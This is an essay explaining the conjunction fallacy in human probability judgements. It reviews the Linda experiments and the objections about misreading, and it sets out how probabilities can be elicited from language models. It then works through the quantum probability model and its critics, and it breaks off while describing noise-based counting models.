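# The conjunction fallacy in language models' probability estimates, and whether quantum probability explains it

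## The conjunction rule and how people break it

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Someone commits it by judging "an earthquake and a flood" more probable than "a flood". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the fallacy. Their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported tests on more than 3,000 people. Most were students, but physicians and professional forecasters also made the mistake.

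Psychologists still disagree about what causes the conjunction fallacy. Some attribute it to noise in people's judgements. Others model judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory, so that answering one question changes the state from which a person answers the next. The fallacy now has practical importance too, because people ask language models (programs trained to predict the next piece of a text) how likely some future harm is, and many of these harms are combinations of events.

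### The rule and its neighbours

Let A be a severe flood next year and B an earthquake next year. "A and B" is a conjunction, and A and B are its conjuncts. Exactly one of four cases will occur, and the last column gives an invented probability for each.

| Case | A (flood) | B (earthquake) | A and B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 0.10 |
| 2 | true | false | false | 0.20 |
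| 3 | false | true | false | 0.30 |
| 4 | false | false | false | 0.40 |

The flood happens in cases 1 and 2, so P(A) is 0.30. The conjunction happens only in case 1, so P(A and B) is 0.10. The difference is the probability of case 2, which cannot be negative. P(A and B) therefore cannot exceed P(A), whatever numbers go into the last column, and the same argument with case 3 shows that it cannot exceed P(B). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. Tversky and Kahneman note that it also holds in several non-standard theories of belief, including possibility theory. A judgement that rates a conjunction as more probable than at least one of its conjuncts is a conjunction error. It is a single error if the conjunction is rated above only one conjunct and a double error if it is rated above both.

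The rule sets a ceiling on the conjunction. There is a floor as well, since two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, then P(A and B) can be any value from 0.3 to 0.6. It is 0.42 if A and B are independent.

Complementarity is the rule that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Anyone who gives the flood a probability of 0.3 must give "no flood" 0.7, so giving it 0.8 breaks the rule.

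Under the law of total probability, P(X) is the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over a set of cases z, exactly one of which must hold. Suppose an earthquake has probability 0.1, and a flood has probability 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.02 if there is none. The flood then has probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.068. The first term, 0.05, is the probability of both an earthquake and a flood. Because no term can be negative, the sum cannot be smaller than any one of them, so the conjunction rule follows from the law. Quantum models of judgement allow for conjunction errors by dropping this law.

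These are all rules of coherence, which require probabilities to be consistent with one another. Calibration measures how well probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% probability will happen. Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated, but anyone can check coherence before the outcome is known. For a risk that may occur once or never, this is often the only check available.

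### Linda

In the best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects a description of a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The test compares two statements about her. The short one says that she works as a bank teller, and the long one adds that she is active in the feminist movement.

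In the main study, subjects ranked eight statements by probability, including these two. Nearly nine in ten ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that "bank teller" appeared in both statements and correct themselves. When subjects didn't, the psychologists tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get them to follow the conjunction rule.

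| Task | People | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements (undergraduates without statistics) | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements (doctoral students in decision science) | 32 | 85% |
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each of the two from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Same ratings, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
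| Choose which of the two to bet on, for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Training in statistics made no difference when the two statements appeared in a long list. It helped when they appeared without the others, but more than a third of the trained students still made the error. Another 58 undergraduates read two short arguments, one explaining that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was more convincing to 65% of them.

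People also make this error on problems other than Linda. When internists ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, an average of 91% placed a typical symptom combined with a very untypical one above the untypical one alone. Asked about a student runner training for the mile, 48% of 96 Stanford undergraduates made a double error by ranking "a fast second half and a mile under four minutes" above both of its conjuncts. Tversky and Kahneman say these rates don't measure how often people err in daily life, because they designed the problems to elicit the error.

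### Joint risks, judged by forecasters

The same paper contains a test much closer to risk assessment. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia estimated the chances of several events in 1983, on a nine-step scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of them judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll. The geometric mean, a type of average that isn't dominated by a few very high answers, was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

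In July 1982 the two psychologists put similar questions to 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the conjunction, more than three times as high. A question about oil gave a similar result, with 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for that fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

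These mistakes are a problem for anyone who plans with scenarios. A well-chosen detail makes a scenario more convincing, but every added detail lowers its probability or at best leaves it unchanged.

### One judge or two groups

Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. This is a between-subjects design, in which separate groups judge the conjunction and the conjunct, and the experimenter compares their averages. In a within-subjects design, each person judges both and can compare them. Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "fallacy" for violations in direct comparison.

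In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, a later reply to their critics, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued that the two designs answer different questions. Testing separate groups shows what people judge intuitively when nothing prompts them to check, while asking one person for both estimates shows whether they follow the rule when it conflicts with their intuition. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers, how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", or both. Of the 36 who estimated both, 64% obeyed the rule. But among the groups that estimated only one, the median answer was "more than 50" for the conjunction and "13–20" for bank tellers.

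When separate groups judge the shorter and longer statements, no particular person has made an error. Kahneman and Tversky answer that a drug trial is still valid even though no patient takes both drugs. A better objection is that the longer statement mentions Poland, which brings to mind a route to a diplomatic break that the other group may not have thought of. This explains how the inconsistency arises but doesn't remove it, because the other group's estimate should also have included the chance of a break by way of Poland.

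Separate calls to a language model resemble the between-subjects design. An ordinary call starts from the text of that call alone, so a model that receives "flood" in one call and "earthquake and flood" in another cannot compare its answers. Unlike two groups of people, who hold different beliefs, both calls reach the same model, and a researcher can repeat each call until the average answers stabilize. Putting both statements into one prompt resembles asking one person to judge both.

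### The representativeness explanation

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda answers to representativeness, the degree to which an instance matches a category or, more broadly, an outcome fits a model of what produces it. When people are asked for a probability, they judge the match and report that instead. Linda matches a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller, because narrowing a description can improve the match even though it can't raise the probability.

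A group of 88 undergraduates ranked the statements only by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% ranked feminist above feminist bank teller and feminist bank teller above bank teller. Across all the statements, average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. When the experimenters removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

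Resemblance explains the forecasts less well, and for those the paper proposes causal links. In a question about a man drawn at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought "has had a heart attack and is over 55" more probable than "has had a heart attack". When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%.

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, review the criticism that representativeness is informal and ill-specified, and add that attempts to define it mathematically fit only some cases. Kahneman and Tversky reply that experimenters can measure representativeness by asking people to judge it, as they do with loudness. This is a fair defence of the Linda result, where one measured ranking predicts another. But it helps little with a new problem for which nobody has collected resemblance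 ratings, and it doesn't predict how large the error should be.

### Whether the answer is a mistake

Some psychologists hold that the subjects reasoned well about a question the experimenters had not meant to ask. On one version of this view, a reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take it to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", and then rating the conjunction as more probable breaks no rule. The "whether or not" wording in the table above blocks that reading, and errors on the rating scale fell from 82% to 57%, so the misreading may account for some of the errors. It need not account for the whole drop, because merely mentioning feminism makes the bank teller sound more like Linda. Separate groups gave average ratings of 3.3 to the plain statement, 3.9 to the "whether or not" version and 4.5 to the conjunction, although the first two mean the same thing.

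Other checks are stronger evidence against the misreading explanation. Of 62 physicians asked how they had understood a symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets designed to discourage the "and not" reading and still found frequent violations. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the online forum LessWrong, points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so they could hardly have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

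Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, raise a different objection, arguing that "probability" can also mean plausibility or credibility in ordinary speech. They argue that people choose such a meaning because the sketch of Linda would otherwise be pointless. They asked 18 Munich students to rank the statements and then explain the word "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Fifteen made the conjunction error, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The error rate was 82–88% when students ranked probabilities, but fell to 0–20% with questions of the form "how many of the 200 women are bank tellers?"

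Tversky and Kahneman found this effect first. In their health survey, 65% of students erred when estimating percentages and 25% when estimating numbers out of 100 men. Errors fell to 11% among students who also estimated the number of men over 55 before they reached the conjunction. Kahneman and Tversky hold that counting helps because it makes it easy to see one set inside the other, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer hold that "how many" removes the ambiguity. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer's problem described a set of 200 women but asked for a probability, 67% of their students still erred, which supports the ambiguity account. The Stanford experiment counts against it, because the separate groups broke the rule even though the question was "how many".

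Hertwig attributed that last result to the word "and", which can join two groups into a larger one, as in "friends and colleagues". *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports joint experiments that he and Kahneman ran with a colleague as referee. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one critical description, either bank tellers or the conjunction. When students also judged an unrelated occupation, the average was 24.6 for bank tellers and about 40 for the conjunction, with either "and" or Hertwig's less ambiguous "and are". Without the extra item, the conjunction still got higher estimates with "and" but not with "and are", as Hertwig had predicted. With five extra items, it got higher estimates with both wordings.

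In a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used the format that had favoured Hertwig, with no extra items. They recruited 1,032 people and found average estimates of 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "and" and 19.6 for "and are". The ambiguity of "and" made no measurable difference. A second character, a rebellious artist's son called James, produced no conjunction effect, as the average for "Republicans and artists" was slightly lower than for "Republicans". The error depends on the material, so one vignette is weak evidence for a general rate.

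Bets can test the conjunction rule without using the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, although the shorter one must appear whenever the longer one does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report another interpretation, that students bet on the number of greens and reds and ignored the order, which would make the longer option the better bet (0.082 against 0.041). That interpretation cannot explain errors in bets on sentences. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues used unambiguous conjunctions and found errors as frequent under betting instructions as under probability instructions.

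A further, philosophical objection is that a single event has no probability, so no answer about Linda can be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky respond that the conjunction rule requires only an ordering, not numbers, and that the ordering follows from logic, because if a conjunction is true, so is each conjunct. They seem right. Misreadings probably inflate the error rates on the classic Linda question, perhaps by a lot, but people do make the error. The forecasters' answers are especially hard to explain away, because each forecaster saw a single statement and gave a percentage.

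### Getting a probability from a language model

A person can be asked to rank, rate or bet. With a language model there are three main methods, and they can disagree.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. If the model writes "3%", that is its stated probability. Researchers can use stated probabilities to measure how large a conjunction error is, to tell whether it is single or double, and to test complementarity and the law of total probability. But models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question may produce 3% on one call and 5% on the next.

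In a forced choice, the model is given two statements and picks the more probable one, as 142 students did in one version of the Linda problem. This shows how the model ranks the statements, but not the probability it assigns to each. Because the model sees both statements at once, the format can only reproduce experiments in which the same person judges both, not those in which separate groups each judge one.

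Before a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can ask "Will there be a flood? Answer yes or no" and read off the token probabilities of the two answers. If "yes" has 0.12 and "no" has 0.48, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the share of "yes" is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies do not give. The result measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no", which may or may not correspond to the probability it would state for the flood.

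Scoring whole sentences by their token probabilities can also mislead. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the opening "Linda is a bank teller" can never be less probable than the same opening continued with "and is active in the feminist movement". The conjunction rule therefore appears to hold regardless of what the text says about Linda. If each sentence ends with a full stop, this guarantee disappears because neither text contains the other, and the longer one can score higher or lower because of its phrasing alone.

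## The quantum account of conjunction judgements

In ordinary probability theory, "feminist and bank teller" is one event, and the order of its two halves makes no difference. The quantum account drops this assumption. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) proposes that people judge the two halves one after the other, and that judging the first changes their state of mind when they judge the second. Linda hardly seems like a bank teller. But someone who has just decided that she is a feminist is thinking about feminists more generally, and can more easily imagine one of them working in a bank.

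The account borrows the mathematics of quantum theory without its physics. Busemeyer and colleagues write that they are "not claiming the brain to be a quantum computer", and they leave the neural basis to later research. They borrow a way to calculate probabilities when order matters. Physicists developed quantum theory in the 1920s because the results of some pairs of measurements depended on which came first. Busemeyer and colleagues think judgements are similar, because people often have no stored opinion to report and instead construct an answer from the question and whatever is on their mind, including their answer to the previous question.

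### Beliefs as an arrow

The table of floods and earthquakes represented beliefs as a list of cases, each with a probability. The quantum model represents them as an arrow of length 1, called the state vector. Each possible answer to a question has its own axis through the arrow's starting point, and the "yes" and "no" axes for the same question are at right angles.

The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. The projection is the stretch of axis between the starting point and the place where a line from the arrow's tip meets the axis at a right angle. If the angle between the arrow and the axis is d, the projection has length cos d and the probability is cos² d. The probability is 1 when the arrow lies along the axis and 0 when it is at right angles to it. A small angle means the person's picture of Linda fits the answer well, so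 Busemeyer and colleagues regard projection as a precise version of representativeness.

The projections onto "yes" and "no" are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the arrow. The arrow has length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the projections, which are the probabilities, sum to 1.

Once the person settles on an answer, the arrow moves onto that answer's axis and returns to length 1. The next judgement starts from there. The equivalent step in ordinary probability theory is conditioning, which discards the cases a new fact rules out and rescales the rest.

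Two questions are compatible if the same set of axes works for both. Each combination of answers then has its own axis, and the model gives the same results as ordinary probability theory. Incompatible questions need separate sets of axes, tilted relative to each other. If "Is she a feminist?" and "Is she a bank teller?" are incompatible, no axis represents "feminist bank teller", so the person has to consider the questions one at a time.

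Busemeyer and colleagues explain incompatibility as a way to represent many features with fewer dimensions. Suppose someone thinks about feminism together with age and sexual orientation, each with two values, which makes 8 combinations, and about four occupations together with two levels of salary, which makes another 8. Representing every combination of all five features would take 64 dimensions. Someone who has rarely thought about feminism and occupations together can manage with 8, using one set of axes for the first group of features and a different set for the second. In a 2009 preprint, *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos add the working hypothesis that experience makes questions compatible. They cite a study in which conjunction errors disappeared when people had direct training with the pairs of events.

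### Linda in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example with invented angles shows how the model produces a conjunction error. The "feminist" axis is at 0 degrees and "not feminist" is at 90. "Bank teller" is at 60 degrees and "not a bank teller" is at 150. After the person reads the sketch of Linda, their belief arrow points to −20 degrees, close to "feminist" and almost at right angles to "bank teller".

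| Judgement | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | cos² 20° | 0.883 |
| Bank teller | cos² 80° | 0.030 |
| Bank teller, once "feminist" is settled | cos² 60° | 0.250 |
| Feminist, then bank teller | 0.883 × 0.250 | 0.221 |
| Bank teller, then feminist | 0.030 × 0.250 | 0.0075 |

Someone who considers feminism first gives the conjunction a probability of 0.221, about seven times the 0.030 for "bank teller" alone. Turning the belief arrow directly to "bank teller" takes 80 degrees and leaves very little of its length. Going through "feminist" first splits this into turns of 20 and 60 degrees, which together preserve much more of the length.

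This violates the law of total probability. The case in which Linda is a feminist contributes 0.2208 to the probability that she is a bank teller. The case in which she is not contributes 0.0877, which is the probability of "not feminist" (cos² 110°, or 0.117) multiplied by the probability of "bank teller" given "not feminist" (cos² 30°, or 0.75). The sum is 0.3085, but the model gives 0.0302 when the person considers "bank teller" directly. The difference, −0.278, is the interference term.

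It arises because the model adds lengths before squaring them, whereas the law of total probability adds the squares. The part of the arrow that reaches "bank teller" by way of "feminist" has length 0.940 × 0.500 = 0.470. The part that goes by way of "not feminist" is −0.342 × 0.866 = −0.296, with a minus sign because the arrow points slightly away from the "not feminist" axis. The two parts largely cancel, leaving 0.174, and the square of this is 0.030. In general, the square of a sum is

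(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Here a² and b² are the two contributions that the law of total probability would add, and 2ab is the interference term: 2 × 0.470 × (−0.296) = −0.278. For the Linda problem this gives

P(teller) = P(feminist, then teller) + P(not feminist, then teller) + interference

A conjunction error appears when the interference term is negative and larger in size than P(not feminist, then teller), which is 0.088 in the example. If the questions are compatible, the two parts of the arrow end up at right angles and cannot cancel, so the interference term is zero and the conjunction rule holds.

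Researchers can estimate the interference term for people too, by asking them for all three probabilities. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos did this with published answers to two problems and obtained −0.36 for one about dice and −0.55 for one about urns. These numbers measure only how far people's answers departed from the law of total probability. Any theory that predicts inflated conjunctions would predict negative numbers here, so the estimates don't show that anything quantum-like produced the departure.

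### Which half people consider first

The error in the example depends on which event people consider first. Starting with "bank teller" gives 0.0075, which is below the probability of either event, so there is no fallacy. The model therefore needs a rule for the order, and Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people start with the more likely event. Among their reasons are that this event matches the story better and so comes to mind sooner, and that people tend to ask first the questions they expect to answer "yes". They make an exception for causes and effects. When people judge whether cigarette taxes will rise and teenage smoking will fall, they presumably start with the tax.

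The rule requires people to know which event is more likely before they estimate the probability of the conjunction. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that ranking two single events is easy. This seems plausible for the Linda problem, but the rule is still an assumption that doesn't follow from the geometry.

There is some evidence that the order of the ratings affects how often people make the error. In an experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues cite, one group rated the unlikely event before the conjunction and gave them average probabilities of 0.14 and 0.17, a difference small enough to be chance. A second group rated the conjunction first and gave the unlikely event 0.18 and the conjunction 0.26. In the first group 31% of people made the error, compared with 57% in the second. On the quantum account, someone who has just rated "bank teller" tends to start from it when judging the conjunction,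 and then no error is possible. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just written down a number for "bank teller" may notice that the conjunction should not exceed it.

Busemeyer and colleagues also applied the model to a task in which the order of evidence was explicit. Two of them had asked 291 students to judge the guilt of suspects in invented criminal cases, with the prosecution speaking either before or after the defence. When both sides had strong evidence, the average probability of guilt was 0.54 if the defence spoke last and 0.69 if the prosecution did. The fitted quantum model gave 0.53 and 0.70. A rival model, in which people average each new piece of evidence into their existing opinion, gave 0.44 and 0.76. This is reasonable support for the idea that one piece of evidence changes how people interpret the next, although the task did not involve conjunctions.

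### What the model forbids and predicts

Double conjunction errors are impossible in the model. The probability of the conjunction is the probability of whichever event comes first, multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it cannot exceed that event's probability. It can exceed only the other one. The largest possible error is therefore the difference between the two conjuncts, and it shrinks to nothing when they are equally likely. Average ratings from one study in the 2011 paper fit this well:

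| Pair of events | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Both likely | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Individuals do make double errors, mostly when both events are likely. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute these to random error, which can easily reverse the order of three similar numbers and disappears from averages. That can't be the whole explanation for Tversky and Kahneman's problem about the student runner, where nearly half the students made a double error. If students considered all three statements equally probable and made independent errors of the same size, the conjunction would rank highest only a third of the time. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos also suggest that people may sometimes fuse two events into a new concept with its own axis. A fast finish to a four-minute mile could be such a concept.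 But they acknowledge that the model would need a new principle to cover these cases.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the quantum probabilities of an event and its negation must also sum to one. In the example, "feminist" and "not feminist" have probabilities of 0.883 and 0.117. The conjunction of an event with its negation must have probability zero, since an arrow that lies on the "yes" axis has no projection onto the "no" axis. An older account, in which people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its conjuncts, would instead give "A and not A" a probability between those of "A" and "not A", and so predicts errors as large as for other conjunctions. Experimenters have found that errors are much rarer with mutually exclusive events, though they still occur.

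Simple averaging also cannot explain how people judged a fictional college applicant's chances. They thought "accepted at Harvard and accepted at Princeton" more probable than "rejected at Oklahoma and accepted at Princeton". But they thought "rejected at Oklahoma and rejected at Texas" more probable than "accepted at Harvard and rejected at Texas". If people simply averaged, changing the shared half could not reverse the order. The quantum model allows this reversal because the probability of each half depends on what the person has already judged.

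Disjunction errors, in which someone judges "A or B" less probable than A, have the same source as conjunction errors. In the model, people judge "feminist or bank teller" by working out how likely it is that Linda is neither, starting with the more likely negative, "not a bank teller". With the angles above, this has probability 0.970. "Not feminist" then has probability 0.25, so "neither" comes to 0.242 and the disjunction to 0.758, which is less than the 0.883 for "feminist" alone. The example therefore contains both errors, with probabilities falling from feminist (0.883) to feminist or teller (0.758), feminist and teller (0.221), and teller (0.030). An experiment with the Linda story found average ratings in the same order, at 0.83, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.26.

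Both errors require incompatible questions, so a pair of events that people treat as compatible should produce neither. But incompatible questions can produce one error without the other. With the belief arrow at −50 degrees and "bank teller" at 45, the conjunction still gets a higher probability than "bank teller" alone (0.207 against 0.008), but there is no disjunction error, because the disjunction gets 0.504 and "feminist" gets 0.413.

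The quantum account also predicts that people will judge "bank teller, given that she is a feminist" at least as probable as "feminist and bank teller", because the probability of the conjunction is the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of "feminist". The evidence is mixed. In one version of Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack problem, the average estimate was 0.59 for a heart attack given an age over 50, and 0.30 for the conjunction. But people who judged the weather in Seattle rated a conjunction of rain and cold above the corresponding conditional. Busemeyer and colleagues suspect that these people overlooked the condition.

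The model also requires that the more likely event make the less likely one more probable. In the example, the probability of "bank teller" rises from 0.03 to 0.25 once "feminist" is accepted as true. Without such an increase, the model would not predict a conjunction error. Studies have found that conjunction errors are more frequent when one event raises the probability of the other, as the model predicts.

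This requirement is harder to accept for unrelated events. People make the conjunction error almost as often with statements about two different people, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz for a hobby". Busemeyer and colleagues treat this as support for their model, because nobody has experience of Linda and Bill together, so the two questions should be incompatible. But incompatibility only makes interference possible. For the model to produce an error, thinking of Linda as a feminist must also make it more probable that Bill plays jazz, and it is hard to see why it should.

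A similar worry is that the model explains the sign of the interference term after the fact, unless someone works out the angles in advance. People give death by murder a higher probability when a question divides it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance, which requires negative interference. They give death from disease a lower probability when a question divides it into pneumonia and other diseases, which requires positive interference. The model accommodates both results, so it does better than theories that allow only one direction. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a stranger is a likely route to the conclusion and pneumonia is an unlikely one.

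### From a belief to an answer

The 2011 model gives a probability for each belief state but does not describe how a person turns that probability into a written estimate. It therefore has to treat every double error and every failure of complementarity as unexplained noise. Noise may account for much more than these errors. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher ran four experiments to compare the quantum model with one in which people follow ordinary probability theory, but with noise.

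Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) accept in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* that the earlier model dealt only with the rules of probability, and they argue that a full theory must also describe how people produce their responses. Their quantum sequential sampler combines ordinary and quantum rules to produce a subjective probability, then uses sequential sampling to turn that probability into a response. In this kind of process, evidence accumulates in small, partly random steps until there is enough for an answer, so the same belief can lead to different answers on different occasions.

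The quantum model's main rival is the Bayesian sampler, in which people's underlying probabilities obey the ordinary rules and the fallacies come from how people estimate them. Huang and colleagues compared the two models in a new experiment that produced one of the largest data sets on human probabilistic reasoning. They argue that the components of their own model make it more accurate. They were also surprised to find that people systematically overestimated probabilities.

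The theory needs the response stage to explain the overestimation. If people overestimate both an event and its negation, the two estimates add up to more than 1, and no arrow can produce that by projection alone. But the extra stage also makes the theory harder to refute. Double errors and failures of complementarity count directly against the 2011 model, whereas a defender of the newer model can attribute them to the response process. Testing the newer model requires fitting all of it to many judgements at once and checking whether the quantum part improves the fit.

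### The reciprocity objection

In the two-dimensional example, "bank teller" has a probability of 0.25 once "feminist" has been judged true, and the same holds in reverse. The two probabilities must be equal because the angle between the axes is the same in both directions. Physicists call this the law of reciprocity. Ordinary conditional probabilities don't have to be equal in both directions, since almost all nuns are Catholic but very few Catholics are nuns.

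Boyer-Kassem and colleagues point out how much this law demands of any model that gives each answer a single axis. If the questions about Linda are yes-or-no questions, then

P(teller | feminist) = P(feminist | teller) = P(not teller | not feminist) = P(not feminist | not teller)

where the condition is always the answer to the question that came first. The other four conditional probabilities, such as P(not teller | feminist), must all equal 1 minus this number. One number therefore fixes all eight.

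To test this, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues asked French students the two questions outright, varying the order between students. This makes explicit the steps that, according to the quantum account, people go through silently when they judge a conjunction. Besides Linda, the stories were about Bill, who might be an accountant or play jazz; Mr F., a man from a health survey who might have had a heart attack or be over 55; and K., a Russian woman who might live in New York or work as an interpreter. The three experiments had 496, 302 and 354 students. Some used paper and others computers, and students in one experiment were paid. The stories made up seven tasks in all.

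The equations failed in all seven, even with a strict correction for the number of tests. The answers of the 354 students who judged only Linda show how large the failure was:

| Answer to the later question, given the earlier one | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller, after "yes" to feminist | 5 of 62 | 0.08 |
| Feminist, after "yes" to bank teller | 7 of 13 | 0.54 |
| Not a bank teller, after "no" to feminist | 117 of 125 | 0.94 |
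| Not a feminist, after "no" to bank teller | 68 of 154 | 0.44 |

The four shares should be equal, apart from chance variation. One is based on only 13 students, but the shares of 0.94 and 0.44 are each based on more than a hundred.

This rules out the two-dimensional model as a description of these students. Defenders of the quantum account can reply that they never relied on it. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos had already noted in 2009 that reciprocity holds only when each answer is a single axis, and thought people would use such a simple representation only in special cases. In the general model, an answer can be a plane or a higher-dimensional space, so it can include different kinds of feminist, such as young and old. Later papers by advocates of the account treat the single-axis version as a toy model.

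A model with a third dimension need not satisfy the equations. Let "feminist" be the whole floor of a room, and let "bank teller" be an axis that rises from the floor at 45 degrees towards the east. Anyone who has settled on "bank teller" then gives "feminist" a probability of cos² 45°, or 0.5. But someone who has settled on "feminist" may have an arrow pointing in any direction along the floor. "Bank teller" gets 0.5 if the arrow points east and 0 if it points north, so the two conditional probabilities no longer have to match. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this, but they ask for independent evidence of what the extra dimensions stand for, since otherwise a modeller could add them simply to fit the data.

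Richer models still need an order effect, and this follows in one line. If someone makes a conjunction error, then

P(feminist, then teller) > P(teller) ≥ P(teller, then feminist)

so the two orders must differ by more than the size of the error, however many dimensions there are. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found no order effect of any importance in two of the seven tasks, the computer versions of Mr F. and K. Reversing the questions changed the share of "yes" answers by less than five percentage points. They had set the limit for an unimportant effect at ten points, which is generous, so a small order effect could have gone unnoticed. In a third task, the one in the table above, the answers broke a different constraint on order effects, the QQ equality, which also applies to the richer models. They conclude that the quantum account fails in at least three of the seven tasks.

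The questions about Linda produced a clear order effect, but it does not support the quantum account. Of the students in the table, 33% called her a feminist when that question came first, and 56% did so after the question about bank tellers. The model can produce a disjunction error only if that share falls after the bank teller question. It can produce a conjunction error only if more students say "yes" to both questions, with feminism first, than say "yes" to "bank teller" when that question comes first. The shares were 2.7% and 7.8%.

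The best defence against these comparisons is that yes-or-no answers don't show what probability someone assigned. A student who gives Linda a 20% chance of being a bank teller will answer "no", and so will one who gives her 2%. Busemeyer and his co-authors hold that someone judging the conjunction decides whether Linda is a feminist but only estimates the chance that she is a bank teller, so an experiment that demands two firm answers doesn't quite test the process they describe. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that yes-or-no answers can still be evidence against the models, because advocates apply the same models, with the same rules, to such answers in surveys and treat their success there as evidence for the theory.

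Boyer-Kassem and colleagues did not ask their students to judge any conjunctions, and relied on earlier studies to show that the four stories produce the error. Their students may have treated the questions about Mr F. and K. as compatible and would have made no errors. The account could also be right about some stories and wrong about others, but it would then lose much of its appeal as a general theory. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos treat order effects as the sign that two questions are incompatible. By that criterion the questions about Mr F. and K. look compatible, so the model predicts no conjunction errors on two stories where other experimenters have found them.

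## Noise, sampling and confirmation accounts

People whose beliefs obey ordinary probability theory could still make conjunction errors if something went wrong when they turned those beliefs into answers. If that is what happens, the conjunction fallacy gives no reason to adopt quantum probability.

### Random miscounting

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose the probability theory plus noise model, which assumes that people estimate probabilities by counting. To judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, someone thinks of women like her and works out what share are bank tellers. Because memory is unreliable, each time the person checks a woman there is a small probability, d, that they count a bank teller as something else, or something else as a bank teller.

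If the true share is P, the person correctly counts a proportion 1 − d of the bank tellers and mistakenly adds a proportion d of the other women. The average estimate is therefore

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

These random mistakes cancel out on average only when an event's true probability is 0.5. When an event is rare, there are far more chances to count a "no" as a "yes" than the reverse, so the average estimate is too high. For very likely events, it is too low.

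In a later version of the model, Costello and colleagues add extra noise for conjunctions, because someone who has to check two things about each woman has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that 5 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, that 4 of those 5 are feminists, and that d is 0.10 for single events and 0.15 for conjunctions.

| Judgement | True number | Correctly counted | Wrongly added | Average estimate |
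|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.140 |
| Feminist bank teller | 4 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 0.178 |

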